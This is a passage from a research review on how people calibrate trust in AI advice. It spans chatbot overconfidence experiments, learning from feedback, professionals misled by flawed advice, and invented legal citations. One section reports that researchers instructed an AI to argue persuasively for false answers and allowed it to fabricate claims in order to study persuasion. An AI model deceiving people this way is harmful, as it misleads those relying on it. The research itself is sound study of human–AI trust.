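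The table compares the experiments that measured confidence and accuracy both with and without AI. Changes and overconfidence are in percentage points, with confidence ratings treated as percentages.

| Experiment | AI answers that were right | Change in confidence with AI | Change in accuracy with AI | Overconfidence without AI | Overconfidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, Study 2 | 68% | +17.6 | +18.0 | 19.5 | 19.1 |
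| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | About half | +11.7 | +5.5 | 19.5 | 25.7 |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | About half | +4.7 | +3.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no payment | Almost none | +46.3 | −17.6 | 2.0 | 65.9 |

Confidence rose with AI in every row. Whether overconfidence also rose depended mostly on how much the AI improved people's answers. The rows also differ in task, participants and how people were asked about their confidence, so this pattern is only suggestive.

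Shaw and Nave's Study 1 offers a more direct way to estimate the effect of the error rate, because it shows how people did with right and wrong advice separately. If the chatbot were right on a share s of the puzzles, its users' accuracy would be:

Accuracy = 31.5 + 39.5 × s

If their confidence stayed at 77%, they would be as overconfident as people working alone when the chatbot was right about 66% of the time. That is close to GPT-4o's 68% accuracy on the law-school problems, where AI made almost no difference to overconfidence, though the match may be luck. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, they would be overconfident by only about 8 points, less than half as much as people working alone.

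The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that confidence stays fixed. People might become surer of a chatbot that seldom made mistakes, which would offset some of the improvement. However, confidence in Study 1 didn't noticeably depend on how many wrong answers people had received. The experiments therefore don't support a general claim that AI makes people more overconfident. With a good enough AI, the same behaviour could make them less overconfident on average.

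Even if AI made people's confidence more accurate on average, they could still be far off on particular answers. In Study 3, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were after each puzzle, before anyone learned whether they were right. When the chatbot was available, average confidence was 82.2%, with no detectable difference between the puzzles it got right and those it got wrong. But people solved 74.4% of the puzzles it got right and 37.7% of those it got wrong, so they were overconfident by about 8 points on the first group and about 44 on the second.

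The high rate of planted errors can't easily explain this result, because the comparison is between the same people's reactions to right and wrong answers from the same chatbot. A more accurate chatbot would mislead people less often, but nothing here suggests they would be less sure of themselves when it did. However, the averages include puzzles for which people never opened the chat, so the chatbot's answer couldn't have affected their confidence. The averages might therefore hide a modest drop in confidence among people who read a wrong answer.

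People still had some sense of which answers were doubtful. Each 10-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 55%. But people showed no sign of noticing when the chatbot had misled them.

One possible explanation is that people felt unsure when the question was hard, rather than when the chatbot's answer was flawed. On the law-school problems, GPT-4o may have made most of its mistakes where people also struggled, which would help explain why confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. Shaw and Nave, by contrast, assigned the chatbot's errors at random, so a puzzle's difficulty gave no clue to whether the chatbot was wrong. If this explanation is right, someone who checks only the answers they feel unsure about will catch some of an AI's mistakes on hard questions, but few on questions that look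 easy.

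## Do people learn from an AI's mistakes?

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues told some participants, but not others, which of an AI's answers were wrong. These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether seeing an AI's errors teaches people when to trust it. People did learn this, but only when they had ground-truth feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer soon after deciding.

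### Five conversations with an adviser

In Experiment 1, 123 US undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. For example, they had to choose which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size. The questions were tricky enough that students got only 49% right, about the same as random guessing.

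Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. They covered questions the student had felt sure about, two of which the student had answered incorrectly. Depending on the student's group, the AI argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, two of them or none. The student saw the correct answer after each of these conversations.

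In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the student's original answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. The AI's answer was right about half the time. Jones and colleagues recorded how often students switched answers.

Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI's argument on that question was always for a wrong answer. In Experiment 4, the participants were adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback.

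The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Average initial confidence on fifth question | AI always right before | AI right half the time before | AI never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
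| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When people got feedback, they followed an AI with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but without feedback the AI's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 2, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Jones and colleagues ran Experiments 1 and 2 at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed in other ways. Random assignment in Experiment 3 rules that out. The 10-point difference in Experiment 3 was opposite to the expected direction, but it could easily be chance.

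People who feel unsure sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues estimate that this alone would make people switch about 40% of the time in Experiment 1, so the 61% who followed the AI with the worst record is less extreme than it looks, though still clearly too many. In Experiment 3, where students felt sure, the equivalent figure is about 3%, and the 21% who followed the never-right AI was not clearly above that. Seeing the AI fail four times was therefore nearly enough to protect people who already knew the answer, but not people who didn't.

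Feedback also made students easier to mislead when it correctly showed them that the AI was reliable. In Experiment 3, students who had seen the AI proved right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time when the AI was then wrong, even though they had been about 95% sure of their answer. Among students who had the same conversations without feedback, 38% did so. With 39 to 61 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Of the conditions tested, the one where students saw the AI proved right is the closest to ordinary use of a good chatbot, which is usually right and occasionally wrong.

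The conversations also affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. On the confidence scale in these experiments, 0% meant being entirely unsure between two answers, so a rating of 21% corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right, and 76% to about 88%. In Experiment 1, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers went from 51% to 47%. Overconfidence therefore rose from about 10 points to about 41. In Experiment 4, where people started out very sure and were wrong half the time, the fifth conversation lowered overconfidence from about 45 points to 28. That improvement is largely due to the choice of questions, since Jones and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that people were confidently wrong about.

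### Noticing an error without doubting the adviser

Even without feedback, students resisted some of the AI's false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. The difference was present in the first conversation, before the AI had any record, and didn't grow, so students seem to have been reacting to the individual claims. Those with the never-right AI kept many of their correct answers, but by the fifth conversation they trusted the AI as much as the other students did.

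Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. For example, a keen gardener might ignore a chatbot's advice to prune a plum tree in January, then accept its advice about a fern without question.

Students' ratings of the AI reflected its accuracy slightly better than their behaviour did. After Experiment 2, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the AI had been wrong. They gave the always-right AI 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each, so they couldn't tell an AI that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. In Experiment 1, where students got feedback, the ratings were in the correct order, at 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. But the students who gave the always-wrong AI 5.6 had just followed it 61% of the time. They also couldn't say why it had been wrong, and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception about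 equally likely. Students gave these ratings at the end, so some may have judged the AI partly by how often they remembered rejecting it.

People would have less need for an AI's track record if they could spot its false claims one at a time. Across the four experiments, how well they did this depended on how confident they already were. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than a false one if the person had been 50% confident, but 17 points more persuasive if the person had been 90% confident. Most of this difference arose because people who were initially right were much harder to persuade when they were more confident. People who were confidently wrong were only a little harder to persuade than people who were hesitantly wrong.

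This protection is weaker than it sounds, because people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong. The questions were unusually tricky, so people's firm beliefs are probably more accurate in daily life. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and on such questions true and false answers were about equally persuasive.

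The discussion itself also seems to matter. In Experiment 3, some students saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer instead of having a conversation. Hints changed fewer minds (17% on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations), but without feedback, false hints in the first four rounds were as persuasive as true ones. Arguing with the AI apparently gave people a chance to find the flaws in a false claim. With feedback, students still learned from the hints' record, following them 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong, so they didn't need rapport with the AI to learn whether it was reliable.

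### Trust that starts high

In Experiment 4, some people talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, whom the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with the human adviser.

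An adviser's record then affected whether people followed the AI, but hardly affected whether they followed humans. People followed human advisers 51% of the time after four right answers and 45% after a mixed record, a difference that could be chance. These advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the subject. Their typical message was 56 characters long, versus 237 for the AI's, and they made false statements in 35% of conversations even when arguing for a true answer. Right answers would presumably have increased people's trust more if the adviser had been a knowledgeable friend or a physics teacher.

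Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time at the start, 90% after four right answers (not a clear increase), and 55% after a mixed record. The comparison with the start is slightly unfair, because the AI usually argued for the truth in the first conversations but did so only half the time in the last. After the researchers adjusted for this, the increase was from 74% to 90%. Students in Experiment 3 also followed the AI more after seeing it succeed. So confirmed successes probably increase people's trust in an AI somewhat, but people have most of that trust before they see how it performs.

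### Why earlier studies were more encouraging

Yaniv and Kleinberger, and later Pescetelli and Yeung, found that people could sometimes judge a human or simulated adviser without feedback. There are two likely reasons why the students in Jones and colleagues' study couldn't.

Participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's study guessed the dates of historical events, and an adviser who dated the US Constitution to 1450 was clearly unreliable. People can tell much less about an adviser from a choice between two answers, because the wrong answer usually looks reasonable too. An AI can also make an odd answer seem reasonable by explaining it fluently.

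Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could use agreement as a clue, trusting advisers who shared the opinions they felt surest about. Jones and colleagues removed this clue. Their students felt sure of all four of their answers, but only two were right. The always-right AI agreed with the two correct answers and the never-right AI agreed with the two wrong ones, so both agreed with students equally often. In everyday life, people are usually right about the things they feel surest of, so an AI's disagreement on those things is evidence that it is unreliable. Jones and colleagues' experiments may therefore understate what people can learn without feedback.

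The AI's instructions probably pushed the results in the same direction. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, whereas an ordinary chatbot gets things wrong by accident and is free to back down. Even so, across the experiments, GPT-4.5 conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a true one. Someone who challenges an ordinary chatbot on a doubtful claim may therefore learn more than these students could.

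It is less clear how other limits affected the results. Five conversations in one sitting may be too few for people to pick up subtle signs of unreliability. Nobody earned money for right answers, and people with more at stake might have been more careful. Everyone who went without feedback was an undergraduate at one university, and the models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, are both more than a year old. No group used an AI that was right 95% of the time, so the experiments show how people respond to very good and very bad records, but not how long they would take to notice a small change.

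### Learning which answers to doubt

To decide which of an AI's answers to check, people need a sign that distinguishes the good ones from the bad. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret one such sign, the AI's stated confidence.

Two hundred people watched 50 brief animations of coloured dots. After each one, they saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four groups of participants, but its confidence differed between them. It was accurate on average for one group, too high for another, too low for a third, and reversed for the fourth, so that the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. Participants learned after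 every round whether they had judged correctly.

People learned quickly. With the overconfident AI, they correctly judged whether its answers were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers, down from 62% at the start, and 92% of its right ones, so they had become much better at telling the two apart, not simply more suspicious. With the reversed AI, 44% of people never learned to read its confidence, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

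Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. A person hears the AI's stated confidence c and converts it into their own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is how much the person trusts the AI in general, and w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. After each answer, they adjust both according to how surprised they were:

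New b = b + α × (g − v)

New w = w + α × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c))

The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α sets how much the person adjusts after each surprise. Li and Steyvers let α differ between people, between b and w, and between right and wrong answers, but a single rate is enough to show how the model works.

On average, participants began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they would give an answer the AI was 90% confident in about an 89% chance of being right. With a learning rate of 0.18, seeing that the answer was right would raise their estimate for the next answer given with 90% confidence to only 90%, while seeing that it was wrong would lower the estimate to 76%. If the AI had instead been wrong on an answer it gave with 50% confidence, their estimate for answers given with 90% confidence would fall only to 88%.

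The model plausibly explains what Jones and colleagues found. Someone who already trusts an AI is hardly surprised when it is right, so its successes raise their trust only a little, while a confident mistake lowers it sharply. Without feedback, the person never learns g, so b and w stay the same however many mistakes the AI makes.

Ordinary chatbots are harder to learn from than the AI in Li and Steyvers's experiment. That AI showed its confidence as a number, which the researchers made so informative that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Chatbots usually don't give such a number, and their tone is a poor guide to their accuracy. Their replies may still contain other clues. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, when the AI argued for false answers, it used mathematics less often and more often began by acknowledging the other person's view. People might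 learn to notice such habits with enough feedback, though the habits would probably change with the next model.

Shaw and Nave's third study also suggests that feedback helps, although participants received it together with payment.

### Weeks and months of use

Few studies follow people for longer than one sitting, and those that do seldom check whether the AI was right. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their average ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points a day, and they became more inclined to take its advice. But they rated its responses about equally appropriate throughout.

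The advice may have been good, which would make growing trust reasonable. But participants had little chance to find out in five days, and nobody scored the advice for quality. About 10% of those who began dropped out, and if people who disliked the AI were more likely to leave, the averages would look more favourable than they should. Every participant used an AI, so there was no comparison group without one.

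The rise seems to conflict with Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues, in which trust stayed level without feedback. One difference is that Akbulut and colleagues asked people how they felt about advice, while Jones and colleagues recorded whether people changed an answer. The students in Experiment 2 also followed the AI so often from the start that the rate could rise only a little.

A six-month study comes closer to measuring calibration, but it is too small to settle much. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times, with between 21 and 36 people each time. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. In the last survey, 48% of participants (11 of 23) solved the most complex of four maths problems, while belief that the answer was correct was about 35 points higher.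 This gap suggests serious overconfidence, although the two figures may describe partly different people, because participants rated their answers only if they had used ChatGPT. The gap was wider on harder problems, but that doesn't show it grew over months of use. Some participants also left and others joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group.

People don't always report becoming more dependent on AI as they use it longer. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, for purposes such as managing stress. They reported more attachment to it and more satisfaction, but no measurable increase in dependency. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study that assigned 1,400 US adults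 to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Each week, participants reported whether they preferred AI or humans for personal advice. Such preferences could grow whether or not the advice is good, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of people's confidence.

### How much feedback everyday uses give

If feedback determines whether people learn to judge an AI well, the same person could learn to do so in one part of life but not in another. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, hard to interpret or missing.

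Programmers get some of the best feedback on AI's mistakes. Code that fails to run produces an error message within seconds, whether or not the programmer doubted it. Developers' opinions have changed as we would expect if they were learning from these errors. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of the most experienced developers said they highly distrusted the tools. Developers had clearly noticed errors, though falling trust doesn't prove that they had become better at picking out bad code.

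The programmers' most common complaint was about answers that are "almost right". Code can run and still round a payment the wrong way or leave out customers whose names contain an accent. Programmers learn from error messages when code fails to run, but they have to find these other mistakes themselves. Similarly, the spacecraft students who had experienced missed alarms still accepted wrong diagnoses. Programmers would also get feedback on wrong output if they tested it against a known result.

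Experienced programmers also supervise AI differently from new ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving every step. It's also possible that the product had improved, or that people who trusted it less had stopped using it before their 750th session. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

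People can usually find out whether an AI's factual claim is right, but checking is optional. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that chatbot users can quickly compare a claim with an outside source, while people using other decision aids often can't check before they have to act. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that users have to decide which answers to check, and that what they learn depends on that choice.

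Suppose a student asks a chatbot for 100 historical facts and 10 of the answers are wrong. The student looks up the 20 that sound odd and finds 6 errors. They would correctly conclude that odd-sounding answers are wrong 30% of the time. But they would have no evidence about the other 80 answers, and might assume that all of them are right when 4 (5%) are wrong. If the student looked up ten of those 80 at random, they would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one error. *Verification Without Distrust* raises the possibility that some people check chatbots out of routine, whether or not they trust them. If so, they would get feedback on both the answers they believed and the ones they doubted, and should end up better calibrated than people who check only when something seems off.

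People sometimes find out whether an AI was right by acting on its answer. A traveller who relies on a chatbot for a museum's opening hours will see whether the museum is open when they arrive. They could easily have looked up the hours beforehand, but even this late feedback is clear, and if the museum is closed, they will probably check the next museum's website.

Personal advice seldom gets such a clear test. Someone who follows a chatbot's diet advice may wait months for a result, and a new job or cycling to work could also explain it. A job application could be rejected because of the cover letter the AI wrote or because another candidate was better. If a woman takes a chatbot's advice not to confront her brother about money and they stay on good terms, she can't know whether a frank conversation would have gone better. In these cases people may have only their impression of the advice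 to judge it by, and the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that this impression can improve with use alone.

People often use one chatbot for all these purposes, so its success on tasks they can check might lead them to trust it on tasks they can't. A programmer who has watched an AI fix hundreds of bugs has good evidence about its code but almost none about its divorce advice. Jones and colleagues used the same kinds of question for each adviser's record and its final test, so their experiments can't show whether people carry trust from one kind of question to another.

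## Do expertise and training protect professionals?

Most participants in the experiments on confidence and feedback were students or online volunteers, and few of the questions were about a field they knew well. Professionals should be harder to mislead. A radiologist can compare an AI's assessment of a mammogram with the thousands they have read. Jones and colleagues also found that people with a correct answer were much harder to persuade when they felt sure of it.

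People tend to miss a machine's errors when they are busy and when the machine is usually right, and both conditions apply to professionals. Studies of doctors, lawyers and software developers show that expertise sometimes helps a great deal and sometimes hardly at all.

### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half of them got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations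 for three of the six cases.

Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9% and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

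Those averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Among those who did, the difference would then be about 40 points.

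The course may still have helped, since every physician in the trial had taken it and an untrained group might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians do with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether bad advice is worse than none. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence of this kind as a "signal" that needs confirmation, partly because it lacks such comparisons.

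*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, which did include a group without AI. In it, 58 physicians with AI training worked on up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If scores in the two trials were comparable, physicians in the other trial whose AI was wrong on half the cases would still have done about 30 points better than physicians without AI.

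That comparison probably overstates how much the AI helped. If the physicians given some flawed advice scored 84.9% on the three cases where the advice was sound, as the other group did overall, they must have averaged about 62% on the three where it was wrong. That would mean physicians scored almost 20 percentage points higher with wrong advice than with none. It's more likely that the cases in the two trials differed in difficulty, or that physicians who adopted a wrong diagnosis still earned marks for sensible evidence and next steps.

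### Junior and senior radiologists

In a 2023 experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

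A newer experiment has more encouraging results about experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 residents (doctors training to be radiologists). Ten were early in their training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

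Each resident read 15 reports about fictional patients, written by GPT-4 Turbo and checked by two breast radiologists. Every report included an AI estimate of the chance of cancer and a short interpretation. In one version of each case, the estimate fit the radiologists' judgment, and in the other it was 33 to 80 percentage points away from that judgment. Residents saw only one version of each case. They classified the findings, recommended a next step (such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year), and rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5.

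The table compares how often doctors in the two experiments were right. The 2023 figures are for reading mammograms, and the 2026 figures are for recommending what to do next.

| Doctors | Correct with right AI advice | Correct with wrong AI advice | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists, 2023 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Most experienced radiologists, 2023 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
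| Early-stage residents, 2026 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Advanced residents, 2026 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

For patients with cancer, a wrong AI estimate cut the early-stage residents' share of correct recommendations from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents did slightly better on these patients when the AI was wrong, though probably by chance.

Advanced residents were also much better at telling good estimates from bad ones. Their median confidence was 5 when the AI's estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 among early-stage residents. The early-stage residents had noticed that something was wrong, but often not enough to overrule the AI.

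Wrong advice barely affected fourth- and fifth-year residents in the 2026 experiment, although it had misled highly experienced radiologists in 2023. One likely reason is that the residents didn't have to interpret any images. They were given a written description of the lump's shape and edges, and a doctor who knew the rules could work out the risk from that without the AI. Someone reading a mammogram first has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lump, and a wrong suggestion can influence that decision. The AI's errors in the 2026 experiment were also large, and an estimate only 10 points too low might have fooled the advanced residents too.

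The early-stage residents had less knowledge to rely on, and they put only 44% of the cancers in the right category even when the AI's estimate was correct. With ten residents in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the breast-imaging rotation from the benefit of longer training.

In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good system's would be. Sánchez describes a much larger test, the MASAI trial, in which about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

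With AI support, 1.55 per 1,000 women discovered a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 without it, a difference that could be chance. If radiologists had become careless about cancers that the AI missed, the rate with AI should have been higher. This is a good example of professionals checking less without any visible loss of accuracy, but it may not carry over to chatbots, because the software reads images and doesn't write persuasive explanations.

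### What happens during a consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 family doctors in Spain who had to question patients and form diagnoses at the same time, as they do in practice. The doctors held 260 consultations with AI-simulated patients, and the researchers chose difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, which it updated as the conversation went on. In the rest, the doctors worked without any outside help.

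Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. The assistant improved accuracy overall, though the doctors without it could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic.

The researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations but hid its suggestions, to estimate how often doctors would make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its advice.

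When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same main diagnosis as the AI 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. So most of the apparent overreliance was probably coincidence, and seeing the suggestion would account for only about 17 of the 56 matches per 100 consultations. Even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). It points in the same direction as the results from Pakistan and the early-stage residents, but it's weak evidence by itself. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, although the doctors who graded the diagnoses didn't know which consultations had used it.

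The best evidence from real clinics shows no sign of doctors simply adopting an AI's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,069 patients due to see one of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report containing their medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds before the consultation. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used it.

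Tao and colleagues tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. They also found no clear difference when they looked separately at medical history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment. They call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists weren't directly adopting the chatbot's conclusions.

That seems too strong, because the chatbot's report and the specialist's notes contradicted each other in fewer than 6% of cases, and for more than a quarter of patients the specialist had recorded no diagnosis to compare. Specialists who accepted everything the chatbot wrote would seldom have had to change their minds, so their notes could look much like other specialists' notes. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for making decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features,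 so some probably used them.

The trial also made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. It included no planted errors, so it can't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong diagnosis. Its results are evidence against wholesale copying under these conditions, but they don't contradict the experiments in which bad advice misled doctors.

### Court filings with invented citations

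In June 2023, a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Similar mistakes continued, though the programmer Willison (2025) recalls assuming that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against them. By late May 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had collected 116 examples from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

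The total has since grown twentyfold, reaching 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin's database covers legal arguments that misuse real cases as well as those that cite invented ones. In one British decision from November 2025, for example, a lawyer had cited one fabricated case and misrepresented four others. Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers.

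New cases have declined during 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had found 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full three months, though he may still find more. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem overall.

The number has still risen steeply over a longer period. The database has 1,390 cases from 2026, about 60% of its total. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from the legal technology site Vaquill, uses the same data and counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

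These numbers don't measure how often lawyers who use AI file invented citations. Researchers can't calculate that rate because they don't know how many false citations lawyers file or how many filings they prepare with AI. As UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out, the databases contain only cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Even counts of the reported cases differ. In early June, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797.

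Meanwhile, AI use keeps growing, so courts can catch more filings with invented citations even as the rate falls. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Suppose lawyers prepare a million filings with AI one year and courts catch 200 with invented citations. If lawyers prepare three million the next year and courts catch 360, the count has risen by 80%, but the rate has fallen from 20 per 100,000 filings to 12. The count could also rise because judges started checking more citations, or fall because they got tired of writing about the invented ones.

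Court filings that cite cases invented by AI show that expertise can fail to protect professionals even against errors they could easily catch. Lawyers know how to check whether a case exists, and it takes only a minute or two with a legal database. Those who filed invented cases either didn't check or didn't check carefully enough. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and courses for lawyers on using AI.

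Catching AI's other legal mistakes takes more skill. Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A lookup tool can detect a case that doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument, and they have to know the client's situation to spot a needless concession. If AI continues to invent fewer cases, a larger share of its remaining errors will be ones that only a lawyer who knows the client's case can catch. Those errors are also less likely to be recorded in any database.

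### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Software developers often learn within seconds that an AI's code doesn't run, but they get no such signal about whether the AI is saving them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' impressions of their speed with the time they actually took.

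They recruited 16 developers, each of whom regularly contributed to a large, established software project. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years. They listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Developers who could use it mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, and the researchers calculated:

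Change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. After finishing all their tasks, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20%. In fact, AI had increased it by 19%. For a task that would have taken two hours without AI, a typical developer believed that it had taken about 1 hour 36 minutes with AI, when it had really taken about 2 hours 23 minutes.

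The experiment was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would mean that the developers were wrong about whether AI helped. They made this mistake despite their expertise and despite having completed real tasks both with and without the tools. Specialists who were asked to forecast the result did even worse. Those in machine learning predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and those in economics predicted 39%.

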